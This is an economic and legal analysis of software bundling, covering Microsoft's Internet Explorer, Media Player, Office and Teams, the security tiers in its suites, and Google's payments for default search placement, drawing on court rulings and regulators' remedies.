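Part of the early rise reflects a better product. Thomas Penfield Jackson, the judge who tried the government's case, accepted that Internet Explorer would not have gained so much if it had stayed inferior. But he also noted that its share began to climb faster after version 3 came close to Navigator in quality, in late 1996, and months before version 4 won a significant number of press comparisons. An internal Microsoft presentation of February 1998 concluded that many customers considered the two browsers equal and had no strong reason to switch. Improvement seems to have removed the reason to seek out Navigator, after which the browser people used depended on distribution.

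Including Internet Explorer in Windows was probably not enough by itself to displace Navigator. PC makers could still add Navigator, which remained in greater demand than Internet Explorer well into 1998. Jackson attributed Navigator's decline to Microsoft's whole set of measures, especially those that kept Navigator away from PC makers and internet providers. Netscape could still mail out disks, but recipients in such campaigns used fewer than 2 percent of them as intended. Downloading a browser over a telephone line was slow and put off beginners.

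Some of the deals mattered less than Microsoft had hoped. Windows included a tool for signing up with an internet provider from a list, and Microsoft offered providers places on that list in return for accepting restrictions on supplying Navigator. Only 2.1 percent of new internet users signed up through the tool over two years. The restrictions were more valuable to Microsoft than the list was to the providers, because the restrictions covered copies of Navigator supplied through any channel.

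Microsoft's economist disputed the whole account, relying on a survey in which Navigator's share held steady at about 55 percent for much of 1997 while Internet Explorer took users from smaller browsers. Jackson gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and because Microsoft's executives believed figures that contradicted it.

Netscape also damaged itself in 1998 by abandoning much of its old code and starting again, and it didn't release its next major version until November 2000. The delay came too late to explain Netscape's losses in 1996 and 1997, but it helps explain why Internet Explorer went from half the market to nearly all of it.

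### What the courts decided

Jackson ruled against Microsoft in April 2000 and in June ordered it to split into two companies, one for operating systems and one for everything else. A year later the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. It condemned the mixing of browser and Windows code, the removal of the uninstall option, the exclusive deals with internet providers, and all but one of the restrictions on PC makers. It let Microsoft bar PC makers from replacing the Windows desktop with another interface, because doing so would drastically alter Microsoft's copyrighted work.

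But the appeals court found nothing unlawful in giving the browser away, or even in paying people to take it. It also rejected the claim that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, because the government had neither defined a browser market nor shown what would keep newcomers out of it. It cancelled the break-up because Jackson had heard no evidence on disputed facts about the remedy and had given secret interviews to journalists.

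The court sent the tying claim back to be reconsidered under the rule of reason, but barred the government from any argument that needed a precise definition of the browser market. In its September 2001 press release *Justice Department Informs Microsoft of Plans for Further Proceedings*, the U.S. Department of Justice said it was dropping both the tying claim and its effort to break up Microsoft because further litigation would delay relief for consumers. As a result, no American court gave a final ruling on whether bundling the browser was illegal.

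No court established what would have happened to browsers without Microsoft's conduct. Judge Jackson found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition to operating systems. The appeals judges thought it was enough that Navigator and Java were plausible threats and that excluding such threats could help preserve a monopoly. They reasoned that if plaintiffs had to reconstruct the market that might have been, monopolists would attack their rivals earlier. That is a sensible rule for deciding liability, but it leaves open how good a browser people would otherwise have had.

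The case ended in a settlement, which became a final judgment in November 2002. PC makers gained the right to hide Internet Explorer and promote other browsers without retaliation, and Microsoft had to disclose technical information that other companies needed to make their software work with Windows. Microsoft could still include its browser in every copy of Windows. The judgment expired in May 2011 (Mackie, 2011, *Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends for Microsoft*). The Justice Department said at the time that nearly every market for such software, from browsers to media players, was more competitive than when the judgment began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department’s landmark judgment against Microsoft will expire* (2011).

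That was true of browsers, but the judgment's contribution is hard to determine. Firefox, the first browser to take many users from Internet Explorer, spread mainly through downloads, which faster connections had made easy. Google did use PC makers' new freedom in 2009, when it paid Sony to install its Chrome browser on some machines. The ban on retaliation may have mattered more than any single deal, since Compaq's experience had shown what could happen without such a ban.

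### Six versions in six years

Internet Explorer improved quickly while Netscape was a threat. Microsoft had five or six developers working on it in early 1995 and more than a thousand in 1999, and spent over $100 million a year on development. The first version was plainly worse than Navigator. Reviewers praised the third version, and some rated it as highly as Navigator. By late 1997, about as many reviewers preferred the fourth version as preferred Navigator. AOL's executives were impressed that they could build Internet Explorer into their own program, which they could not yet do with Navigator.

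Users of both browsers gained when Microsoft, which had a distribution advantage, entered a market with one leading product and invested heavily. Jackson found that Microsoft's entry had pushed Netscape to improve Navigator and then to stop charging for it, a finding that Microsoft quoted in its public response. This counts against the view that bundling always harms quality, since Microsoft's entry made both products better.

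The damage to Netscape was slower to appear. Microsoft could pay for its browser out of Windows profits, while Netscape lost its licence income and had to use more expensive ways to reach users. Jackson found that the shortage of money kept Netscape from making technical improvements it might otherwise have made. In 1998 Netscape also decided it could no longer afford to include an up-to-date version of Java.

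Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001, when it already dominated the browser market, and did not release version 7 until October 2006. During those five years, other browsers introduced or popularised features such as tabs, which let users keep several pages open in one window. Internet Explorer had no tabs until version 7 and no built-in pop-up blocker until August 2004. Web designers had to work around its faulty support for common standards. Opera and the Mozilla project, which had taken over Netscape's code, offered better alternatives, but nineteen in twenty people still used Internet Explorer.

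Internet Explorer's security record was poor. In June 2004, criminals broke into web servers and used them to infect visitors using Internet Explorer with software that recorded what they typed. The U.S. government's computer emergency team listed using a different browser as one way to reduce the risk. The journalist Brian Krebs found that in 2006, instructions for exploiting a known, critical, unpatched flaw were publicly available on 284 days for versions of Internet Explorer before version 7, and on nine days for Firefox. On at least 98 days that year, criminals were using unpatched flaws in Internet Explorer to steal personal and financial data.

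Attackers and researchers had more reason to look for flaws in Internet Explorer because most people used it, so the comparison overstates how much worse its code was. The comparison is better evidence of how quickly Microsoft fixed flaws, and on that point it is consistent with Jo's finding that browser makers with very large market shares tended to patch more slowly.

### Why the browser stood still

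The simplest explanation is that Microsoft stopped improving Internet Explorer because no competitor was taking its users. The sequence of events fits. Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004, with tabs and a pop-up blocker. In February 2005 Gates announced a new version of Internet Explorer for existing Windows users, reversing an earlier plan to release improvements only with a new operating system. In 2006 he admitted that the company had waited too long. But at least two other developments at Microsoft in those years could also have held the browser back.

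In January 2002 Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. Thousands of Windows developers stopped their normal work for about two months to look for flaws, and the effort continued in a large security update to Windows XP, released in August 2004. With that update, the browser blocked pop-ups and gave clearer warnings about downloads. This security work explains part of the delay in adding features, and it shows that Microsoft did not completely neglect the browser's security.

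The security drive's two months of code review cannot account for a five-year gap between major versions of Internet Explorer. Microsoft also released major new versions of Windows Media Player during the drive, in January 2003 and September 2004. Media Player came with Windows too, but it was competing with RealPlayer and Apple's iTunes. Both products were subject to the same instructions from Gates, yet the one with active competitors developed much faster. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft also hoped to make money from licensing its media formats, whereas a better browser brought in no direct revenue.

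The delayed release of the next Windows is a better rival explanation. Microsoft had intended to follow Windows XP within a few years, but the project that became Windows Vista ran into serious trouble. The company restarted much of the work in 2004, and Vista did not reach consumers until January 2007. After Microsoft decided in 2003 to stop releasing the browser separately, every delay to Windows also delayed the browser.

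But Microsoft chose to link the two schedules, and it had done the opposite when it had a rival to beat. In 1996 it released Internet Explorer 3 without waiting for a new version of Windows, and in 1997 it delayed Windows 98 until the browser was ready. It tied the browser's release to the next Windows only when hardly any users were leaving, and it abandoned that plan about three months after Firefox 1.0 appeared. The delay probably explains why the gap lasted as long as five years, while the lack of competition explains why Microsoft was willing to accept the delay.

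Microsoft may also have preferred a mediocre web. It had invested in a browser to stop Netscape's from becoming a platform that could replace Windows. In February 1998 the employee who tracked browser share wrote that the battle was close to over and that Netscape no longer controlled the standards. A much better Internet Explorer would also have improved web applications, making Windows less necessary. The documents in the case don't establish whether this reasoning influenced decisions after 2001. If it did, Microsoft let the browser stagnate to protect its Windows monopoly as well as out of complacency, and a dominant browser maker with no operating system to protect might have behaved differently.

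Internet Explorer had passed Navigator by late 1998, but Microsoft kept improving it. Version 5, released in March 1999, included a technique for updating part of a page without reloading all of it, which later became essential to web-based email and maps. Development slowed only after Navigator had collapsed. Investment seems to depend less on a large market share than on whether users are likely to leave, as Jo's model also predicts.

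The case that dominance made Internet Explorer unsafe is weaker than the case that it held back features, because Microsoft made some of the browser's most dangerous design decisions at the height of its contest with Netscape. Version 3 introduced ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page could install and that then had much the same access to the computer as any other software. The controls helped Microsoft compete by giving web developers more power, but attackers could use that power too, and few buyers in 1996 could have judged the risk.

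The technical integration of Internet Explorer into Windows directly created other risks, regardless of how much Microsoft spent on quality. Jackson found that mixing browser code with Windows code made it easier for a virus that entered through the browser to infect the rest of the system, and made a browser crash more likely to bring down the whole computer. When Windows 98 opened Internet Explorer against a user's wishes, it exposed people who had chosen Navigator to security and privacy risks specific to Microsoft's browser.

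Microsoft's security drive of 2002 also began without pressure from other browsers. It followed the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001, which attacked Microsoft's server software. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives, and good ones existed. Microsoft's large customers could therefore see the damage and switch to other server software. Some of the resulting work also benefited Internet Explorer's users, who had not put such pressure on Microsoft.

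Firefox finally ended the stagnation. It was an unusual competitor, since it came from a non-profit foundation and grew out of a project that had begun with Netscape's code. Jackson had warned in 1999 that Microsoft's treatment of Netscape and other companies would deter investment in anything that threatened its main products. Few commercial challengers appeared between 1998 and Google's release of Chrome in 2008, which is consistent with that warning. But investors had reason enough to stay away because it was hard to charge for a browser once Microsoft and Netscape had made theirs free.

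### Windows without Media Player

In 2001 the European Commission extended an existing investigation of Microsoft to the other bundled product, Windows Media Player. *Legal Update* (2001), from Directions on Microsoft, an analyst firm that follows the company, reported the extension that year. Media Player played music and video, including material streamed over the internet. Its main competitor was RealNetworks' RealPlayer.

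In the Commission's theory of harm, bundling gave publishers of music and video a reason to choose Microsoft's format. Supporting several formats cost money, and a publisher who used Microsoft's could reach almost everyone because Media Player was on nearly every new PC. More content in that format would give users less reason to install another player, and the market might then tip towards Microsoft regardless of which player was better.

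In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for withholding technical information about its servers, and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without Media Player. Microsoft released this version, Windows XP N, in 2005 but could keep selling the full version. No major PC maker installed Windows XP N, and by April 2006 Microsoft had, by its own count, sold 1,787 copies of it in Europe, compared with 35.5 million copies of Windows XP.

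The remedy failed because the order did not require a lower price for Windows XP N, the version without Media Player, and Microsoft charged the same for both versions. Buyers who preferred RealPlayer could install it for free on the full version and ignore Media Player. If they chose Windows XP N instead, they got less for the same price and might find that some websites and programs didn't work properly. The full version was therefore at least as good for nearly everyone, including people who disliked Media Player.

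PC makers might have had a different reason to choose Windows XP N. RealNetworks could have paid one to ship it with RealPlayer as the only player. But the PC maker would have had to support a version of Windows that hardly anyone else used and deal with customers whose files did not play. RealNetworks would have gained little from paying enough to cover that, since it could already pay to have RealPlayer installed alongside Media Player. The remedy removed the coercion, in the legal sense, but left everyone's incentives almost unchanged. When the Commission settled its case over Teams two decades later, it obtained a price difference between versions with and without Teams.

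The order also came late. Microsoft had started including the streaming version of Media Player in May 1999, six years before anyone could buy Windows without it. By 2005 Apple was selling music through iTunes, and the new video site YouTube used Adobe's Flash, which ran inside the browser. The market did not tip to Microsoft's format as the Commission had feared. The tie may well have hurt RealNetworks, which settled its own claims against Microsoft for $761 million in October 2005. But publishers found other ways to reach people, and Media Player never had five years without serious competition.

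### The browser choice screen

The Commission's next remedy was a screen that asked users to choose a browser. It followed a complaint about Internet Explorer from the Norwegian company Opera in December 2007. Microsoft first proposed to sell Windows 7 in Europe without any browser, then agreed in December 2009 to show the choice screen for five years. From March 2010, Windows users in Europe whose default was Internet Explorer saw a screen offering twelve browsers. The five most popular appeared first in random order, and users had to scroll sideways to see the other seven.

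This design avoided the main faults of Windows XP N. Users did not have to know about the alternative, look for it or buy a different product. Every option was a complete browser, so users lost nothing by choosing a rival. Those who wanted Internet Explorer could keep it with a click.

The Commission counted 84 million browser downloads through the browser choice screen by November 2010, and Opera reported that its downloads in Europe had more than doubled soon after the screen launched. Downloads overstate how many people switched, because some people try a browser once and go back to the old one.

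The effect on market shares was much less clear. Firefox overtook Internet Explorer in Europe in December 2010, by 38.1 to 37.5 percent, according to the traffic firm StatCounter. But Firefox had mainly held its position while Chrome grew from about 5 to nearly 15 percent in a year. In North America, where Microsoft showed no choice screen, Chrome had reached almost 13 percent by the same month. Google was advertising Chrome heavily in both places, including on its own search page, so most of the shift would probably have happened without the choice screen.

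Microsoft then accidentally created a better test of the choice screen when a Windows 7 update left it out from May 2011 to July 2012, so that about 15 million EU users never saw it. Mozilla reported that daily Firefox downloads fell by 63 percent, to about 20,000, and rose to about 50,000 after the screen returned. It estimated that it lost 6 to 9 million downloads in total. Mozilla stood to benefit from a high estimate, but advertising or a general trend would not easily explain why downloads fell when the screen was removed and recovered when it was restored.

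These results are compatible because a choice screen can be an important source of new users for one company and still have little effect on a market where tens of millions of people are already switching for other reasons. The choice screen also came too late to test whether choice improves quality, because Microsoft had already released two new versions of Internet Explorer since Firefox appeared and was working on a third.

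In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for the missing screen, the first time it had punished a company for breaking such commitments. Microsoft called the omission a technical error and apologised. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports to check that the screen was working. Internet Explorer's share in Europe kept falling throughout the fourteen months without the screen, so the omission was not apparent from the market figures.

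## Office suites, Teams and security tools sold as one package

In 1991 Microsoft was well behind in both main kinds of office software, according to figures in *Ain't it "suite"?* (Gandal, Markovich and Riordan, 2018). WordPerfect earned about 48 percent of the revenue from PC word processors, and Microsoft 23 percent. Lotus, which made the spreadsheet 1-2-3, earned about two-thirds of spreadsheet revenue, and Microsoft 19 percent. By 1998 Microsoft dominated the market, and most customers were buying Word and Excel together in Microsoft Office. Office software is easier to study than browsers because customers paid for it and magazines regularly scored it.

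### Better programs or a better package

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999) that Microsoft won because its programs were better. They compared the scores computer magazines gave to competing programs with the programs' market shares. When a new program became top-rated, it usually took the lead in sales as well. Excel and the Windows version of Word scored well just as customers were moving from DOS to Windows, while Lotus and WordPerfect struggled to produce stable Windows versions.

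Two comparisons in the book support this view. Microsoft's office programs led on the Macintosh, where Apple controlled the operating system, years before they led on PCs. Microsoft's personal finance program, Money, never displaced Quicken, which reviewers preferred, so owning Windows was not enough to win that market.

But Word's review score doesn't show whether a customer chose Word for its own sake or because it came with Excel. Customers also switched to suites around the time they switched to Windows. In 1992 the three main companies sold about 0.6 million suites for Windows and 8.1 million separate word processors and spreadsheets. In 1998 they sold 38.8 million suites and 4.5 million separate programs.

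Gandal and colleagues tried to measure what the suite itself contributed. They used worldwide sales and average prices for Microsoft, Lotus and WordPerfect from 1992 to 1998, and took their quality scores from Liebowitz and Margolis. Their model treats each copy of Windows sold as a potential customer, who could buy one program, a suite, programs from two companies, or nothing. They estimated from the sales figures how much customers cared about price, review scores, the Microsoft name and having a suite. They also estimated whether the people who most wanted a word processor also most wanted a spreadsheet.

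To a large extent they were, with an estimated correlation of 0.46. A large U.S. survey in 2001 found a similar link between using one kind of program and using the other. Customers also valued a suite at about $23 more than its two main programs, perhaps because the programs worked well together or the suite included extras such as PowerPoint. The economists then simulated the 1995 market with and without Microsoft's suite. The results are in dollars per potential customer.

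| What Microsoft sells | Microsoft's profit | Buyers' gain | WordPerfect's profit | Lotus's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and Excel separately | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Word, Excel and the suite | 5.2 | 6.1 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Only the suite | 4.4 | 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Microsoft and its customers both gain from the suite, while its rivals lose about a third of their profits. Customers do best when they can also buy Word and Excel separately, since some want to combine one of the two with a competitor's program. The suite costs about $6 more than Word and Excel bought separately, so a discount does not explain its success in this simulation.

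The exact figures are unreliable because the study has only 62 data points and none of the estimates in its full model is statistically significant. Gandal and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with many other values that were consistent with the data. They discarded about a tenth of these values, which implied that customers buy more when prices rise. In nearly all the remaining cases that the program could solve, the suite still benefited buyers.

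The simulation also assumes that no company leaves the market and that program quality stays the same. But a company that loses a third of its profit could be forced out, as in Whinston's model, or have less to spend on its next version. Novell bought WordPerfect in 1994 and sold it to Corel in 1996 for less than a quarter of what it had paid. The study is good evidence that customers liked suites, but it can't show how suites affected later investment.

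The magazine scores suggest that the source of Microsoft's lead changed. Hardcore Software's *032. Winning With the Suite*, a Microsoft insider's history, quotes the columnist Jim Lauderback, who advised *PC Week* readers in 1993 that with suites it was "better to avoid the dogs than to select the stars". In 2001 the website ZDNet rated Microsoft Office at 7.8 out of 10 and both rival suites at 7.2. Without the marks for how well the programs in each suite worked together, Microsoft and Lotus would have tied at 7.75. Good integration benefits users, but a company that makes only a spreadsheet cannot compete on it.

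Microsoft's control of Windows may also have affected the quality of its rivals' programs. In October 1994 Bill Gates decided to withdraw some programming interfaces that WordPerfect's developers were using to prepare for Windows 95. Microsoft released Office 95 on the same day as Windows 95, and WordPerfect for Windows 95 came out the following year. Novell sued over the decision in 2004. The jury deadlocked, and in 2013 an appeals court ruled for Microsoft, holding that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its rivals. Liebowitz and Margolis may be right that customers chose the better programs, but controlling Windows gave Microsoft's programs an advantage unrelated to its programmers' skill.

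After Office came to dominate its market, it improved more slowly in at least one important respect. Google launched an online word processor in 2006 that let several people edit a document together and see each other's changes immediately. Microsoft did not add this to desktop Word until 2015. Adapting a large, old program is harder than writing a new one, so weak competition may explain only part of the delay.

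### Teams and the price of leaving it out

Microsoft added Teams to Office 365 in 2017 at no extra charge. Slack, whose chat program many offices already used, complained to the European Commission in July 2020. Slack accused Microsoft of "force installing" Teams for millions of people, blocking its removal and hiding its true cost. It also suggested that Microsoft did this because Slack threatened business email, the "cornerstone of Office". This is the defensive kind of tying that Carlton and Waldman describe.

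The Commission reached a similar preliminary view. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing (CFSL, 2026), a campaign group whose members include Microsoft's competitors, quotes parts of the Commission's decision. According to these excerpts, Microsoft saw rival communication tools as a threat to its suites because customers could connect them to more programs from other suppliers. A customer that did this might no longer buy everything from Microsoft.

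Microsoft has two main answers. When it offered to settle the case, Microsoft (2025) pointed out that its suites had included communication tools since 2007, so Teams replaced an older product instead of adding a new category. It also told Fortune (2020) that Slack had lost ground during the pandemic because of "its absence of video-conferencing". Teams had more than 75 million daily users by April 2020, while Slack had last reported 12 million, in October 2019.

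Slack offered video calls, but only for small groups. Zoom, which had no office suite, grew from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, counting a person once for each meeting they joined. Its growth shows that a company without a distribution advantage could still win many users by offering something they urgently needed. This is weaker evidence about chat, because a company that already has Teams at no extra charge will pay for Slack only if Slack's advantages over Teams are worth at least Slack's full price.

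The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023 and a second in June 2024, after a complaint from the German video-conferencing company alfaview. In June 2024 it also sent Microsoft its objections, taking the preliminary view that Microsoft had been illegally tying Teams to its main office applications since at least April 2019, and that limits on interoperability had made the tie more harmful.

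By then Microsoft had started to separate the products, first in Europe in 2023 and then worldwide in April 2024. Large companies signing up for the first time had to buy Teams separately, for $5.25 per user per month. Forrester's *Microsoft Unbundling Teams From Microsoft 365 Is Just A Sneaky Price Hike* (2024) calculated that customers who wanted both products would pay about $3 a month more. Most of the new customers wanted Teams anyway, so removing the bundle altogether left them worse off.

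The Commission considered these changes insufficient. On 12 September 2025 it accepted commitments from Microsoft, which it describes in *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. Microsoft must offer suites without Teams at a lower price and may not give bigger percentage discounts on suites with Teams than on those without it. After competitors and customers commented on the first proposal, Microsoft increased the price gap between some suites with and without Teams by half. Microsoft lists the following minimum gaps, the last of which it added voluntarily.

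| Suite | Gap per user per month |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 and Office 365 E3 and E5 (large organisations) | €8.00 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard and Premium, Office 365 E1 | €3.00 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Basic | €1.50 |
| Microsoft 365 F3 (frontline workers) | €1.00 |

Competing communication tools also get access to customers' data in Microsoft's email, file and identity services that is "effectively equivalent" to what Teams has. Their makers can embed the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint in their own products, and customers who leave Teams can take their messages with them. The commitments on price last seven years, and those on interoperability and data last ten. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and disputes can go to fast-track arbitration. The Commission did not find that Microsoft had broken the law. If Microsoft breaks its commitments, however, the Commission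 can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without proving that the original conduct was illegal.

The price gap corrects the main fault of the Media Player remedy, which gave customers no saving for taking less. But the saving may still be too small to pay for a replacement. In the United States, where Microsoft applies the same rules voluntarily, a large company that drops Teams saves $8.55 a month per user. Slack's Pro plan costs $7.25. Its Business+ plan, which has the single sign-on and security features that many large companies need, costs $15, according to McCann (2026), in *What Did Microsoft’s Teams Unbundling Really Achieve for the UCaaS Market?*

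Customers don't seem to have left Teams in large numbers. McCann puts its share of the collaboration market at over 40 percent in late 2025, and Slack's at around 13 percent. *Microsoft Faces Fresh UK Antitrust Challenge From Slack Over Teams Bundling* (Devlin, 2026) gives 37 and 13 percent for April 2026. The small fall for Teams may only reflect different counting methods. It is also early to judge, because the new prices took effect in November 2025 and many large customers have multi-year contracts.

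The research firm Cavell surveyed more than 400 people who make decisions about Teams at British and American organisations. Eighty-six percent had bought it as part of a Microsoft 365 bundle, and 84 percent said they would have bought it even as a separate product. Cavell's research director concluded that the unbundling had come too late to have much effect. But the respondents had already used Teams for years, and the survey left out companies that had chosen something else. The remaining 16 percent could also matter a great deal to a competitor, because the same share of Teams' roughly 320 million users would be about 50 million people, compared with about 65 million who use Slack.

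CFSL blames Microsoft's sales staff, saying they still promote the version with Teams as the normal choice. It wants the UK regulator to make Microsoft keep separate sales records for the two versions so that an outsider can check. Microsoft began removing volume discounts on its online services on the day the new Teams prices took effect, which makes it harder for customers to tell whether dropping Teams saved them money.

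Slack sued Microsoft in London's High Court in April 2026, again accusing it of tying. Microsoft again blamed the "inferior capabilities" Slack had in 2020. A trial could produce better evidence than the Commission's settlement did, because the court may have to decide how many customers Slack would have won without the tie.

None of this shows that tying Teams to Office made Teams worse. Users complained for years that the desktop program was slow, and in 2023 Microsoft released a rebuilt version that it said was twice as fast and used half the memory. Microsoft was still investing heavily in a product that hundreds of millions of people already had, and competition from Zoom, which remained popular for meetings, was probably one reason.

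### Paying extra to see an attack

Microsoft also uses its suites to sell security software. In 2023 the U.S. list price of Microsoft 365 E3 was $36 a month per user. E5 cost $57 and added stronger tools for protecting accounts, detecting attacks and investigating them afterwards. The CMA's current investigation of Microsoft includes security software. In its invitation to comment, the CMA estimates that Microsoft's main package for managing and securing devices and accounts brought in $1 billion to $1.5 billion in the UK in the 2025 financial year. It puts the package's UK users at 20 to 30 million.

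An attack in 2023 showed why these tiers matter for safety. Hackers linked to China read email stored on Microsoft's servers by 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the U.S. commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts set up by the U.S. government to investigate major incidents, published its report on the attack in April 2024.

The hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, the electronic passes that let people into their accounts. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys after the manual process caused a major outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to forge tokens for government and business accounts too.

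The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. Other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key, and left it online for months after realising that it had no evidence for it. The board found that the company had drifted away from Gates's 2002 instruction to put security ahead of new features.

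The U.S. State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the attack. It was able to because it paid for a higher tier whose logs recorded when someone opened messages in a mailbox, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual activity in these logs. Customers on cheaper tiers had no such records, so they could not have found the intrusion in the same way. The board recommended that cloud companies include such logs in their standard service.

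In the earlier formula, logs increase *o*, the share of customers who can observe safety. Microsoft was charging for logs, although they could expose its own mistakes as well as its customers'. A company that sells both the software and the means of checking it has less reason to make checking cheap. The board did not examine whether weak competition caused Microsoft's failures, so its report is strong evidence of poor security at a dominant company but not of a link with bundling.

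### What changed afterwards

In July 2023, about a week after disclosing the attack, Microsoft agreed with the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency to include more logs at no extra charge. It also extended how long it kept standard logs from 90 to 180 days. The first federal agencies got the extra logs in early 2024. Government pressure and bad publicity seem to have prompted these changes, since no competitor had taken many customers from Microsoft in the week before the agreement.

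Microsoft started a wider security programme in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company linked part of senior executives' pay to progress on security. Its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before Congress for every failing the board had identified. These changes were substantial, but serious failures continued. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that an initial patch had not fully fixed.

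In May 2024 Google quoted the board's findings in a campaign to win customers for its office suite and offered discounts to those who switched. The findings gave buyers a rare, detailed public account of how safe a leading supplier was. Yet Microsoft's revenue from business subscriptions continued to grow by more than 10 percent a year. Replacing a company's email, documents and login system is slow and expensive, so even unhappy customers may have stayed.

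The board can no longer supply such information because the U.S. government dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating attacks on phone companies.

### Do bundled security tools displace better ones?

Rival security companies say that customers give up better products because Microsoft's come with the suite. One maker of security software for mobile devices told CFSL that Microsoft's product only has to be "adequate", while the extra value of a competitor's product has to be "dramatically obvious". The company loses 6 percent of its business each year, all to Microsoft's bundle. One customer, with annual revenue of more than €20 billion, acknowledged that the company's product was better but left to save money.

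The example comes from an anonymous company with an interest in the outcome, and losing 6 percent a year is not being shut out of the market. But the example describes a plausible way bundling could lower safety. A finance department immediately sees the saving from dropping a separate security product, but may never learn which attacks that product would have stopped. Another submission to the CMA, *Comment on the CMA’s Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), adds that some customers keep products they don't use because removing them from the package would cost more.

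Some complaints concern technical access. Another CFSL member says Microsoft gives a customer with 400,000 users the same limit on data requests as one with 50,000. It says that when the member's product reaches the limit, Microsoft tells the customer that Defender, Microsoft's own security product, would not have this problem. If the account is accurate, the limit makes the competing product less effective at detecting attacks. CFSL accepts that Microsoft may restrict access for real security reasons but argues that the restrictions should apply equally to Microsoft's own products.

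The U.S. government's purchases show how an offer of better security can also bring in customers. In 2021, after Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies, Microsoft offered the government its advanced security tools free for a limited time, along with consultants to install them. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2024 that agencies then found it hard to switch and began paying, and that Microsoft displaced some of their existing suppliers. The agencies were probably better protected than before, and might have been better protected still if they had chosen among several products, but nobody ran that comparison.

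Microsoft has long promoted integrated security as safer, because tools that share information about email, devices and accounts can recognise an attack that separate tools might miss. In its reply to the CMA, however, Microsoft (2026) relies mainly on other arguments. It stresses that a single supplier is convenient for small businesses and public bodies, and points out that specialist security companies such as CrowdStrike and Okta have grown large while serving Microsoft's customers. Their success is good evidence that bundling has not shut out every competitor. Microsoft also says that software from Darktrace, a British security company, blocks 25 percent more threats when combined with Microsoft's than either does alone. If so, customers who rely only on the bundle give up some protection.

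Ordinary PCs provide the strongest evidence that a bundled security tool can help. Microsoft estimated in 2013 that about a quarter of the world's PCs had no up-to-date antivirus software, and that these were more than five times as likely to be infected as protected PCs. Including a basic product in Windows protects people who would never have bought one. The German laboratory AV-TEST gave Microsoft's free antivirus its lowest mark for protection several times in 2013 and 2014, but by 2019 Windows Defender was getting full marks. Bundling did not prevent this improvement, and AV-TEST's published scores showed buyers how well the software protected them, which they could not have judged for themselves.

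Separate security products carry risks too. In July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Its software could do so much damage because part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. Microsoft said it could not close the kernel to other companies because of a 2009 interoperability agreement with the European Commission. But that agreement only requires Microsoft to give competitors the same access as its own security products, so Microsoft could also comply by moving its own products out of the kernel. In 2025 Microsoft began testing a way for other companies' security software to run outside the kernel.

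## Google's search defaults and the evidence on switching

Microsoft put its browser, Teams and its security tools into its own products. Google owns the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, but it also pays other companies to make its search engine the default in their products. Users can change a default search engine much more easily than they can avoid a tied product, so search shows how much a default can influence their choices when almost nothing else stops them from switching.

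### What Google pays for

A browser sends questions typed into its address bar to its default search engine. In Apple's Safari, that is Google, which pays Apple a share of the advertising revenue from those searches. One of Google's economists revealed in court that the share was 36 percent. The payments came to about $20 billion in 2022. Mozilla gets most of its income from a similar deal for Firefox.

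Android phone makers that want Google's app store on their phones must sign a contract to preinstall Google Search and Chrome and put Google's search bar on the home screen. Under a second kind of contract, Google shares advertising revenue with phone makers and mobile networks that don't preinstall a competing search engine.

Google spent $26.3 billion on search distribution in 2021. About half of all searches in the United States went through defaults that its contracts secured. Another fifth went through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, which also default to Google.

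A competitor that wanted Apple's default would have to match the dollar amount Apple receives from Google. Microsoft's Bing earns less from each search, so Microsoft would have to give Apple a far larger share of its search revenue than Google's 36 percent. Google had good reason to keep paying, because it estimated in 2020 that without the Safari default it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its iPhone searches and around $30 billion in net revenue.

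### The ruling of August 2024

The US Justice Department sued Google over these contracts in 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search, where it had about 90 percent of the US market, and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. He found that the contracts closed half of the search market to rivals, deprived them of the user data they needed to improve, and reduced their incentive to invest. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) set out remedies, some of which also cover Google's AI assistant, Gemini.

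In the 2024 ruling, Mehta cited a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it would not lose significant search revenue if it made its search engine significantly worse. He treated this as evidence of monopoly power, because a company with real competitors would have to worry that its users might leave. Courts usually look for the power to raise prices, but searching is free, so he reasoned that the power to lower quality without losing customers was equivalent.

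The study was about revenue, which can hold up even when users are worse off. Someone who can't find a good answer in the ordinary results may click on an advertisement instead, which earns Google money. The study also doesn't show that Google could let quality fall indefinitely. Apple's executives testified that they had picked Google because it was the best search engine, so Google might have lost the Safari default if its quality had fallen far enough.

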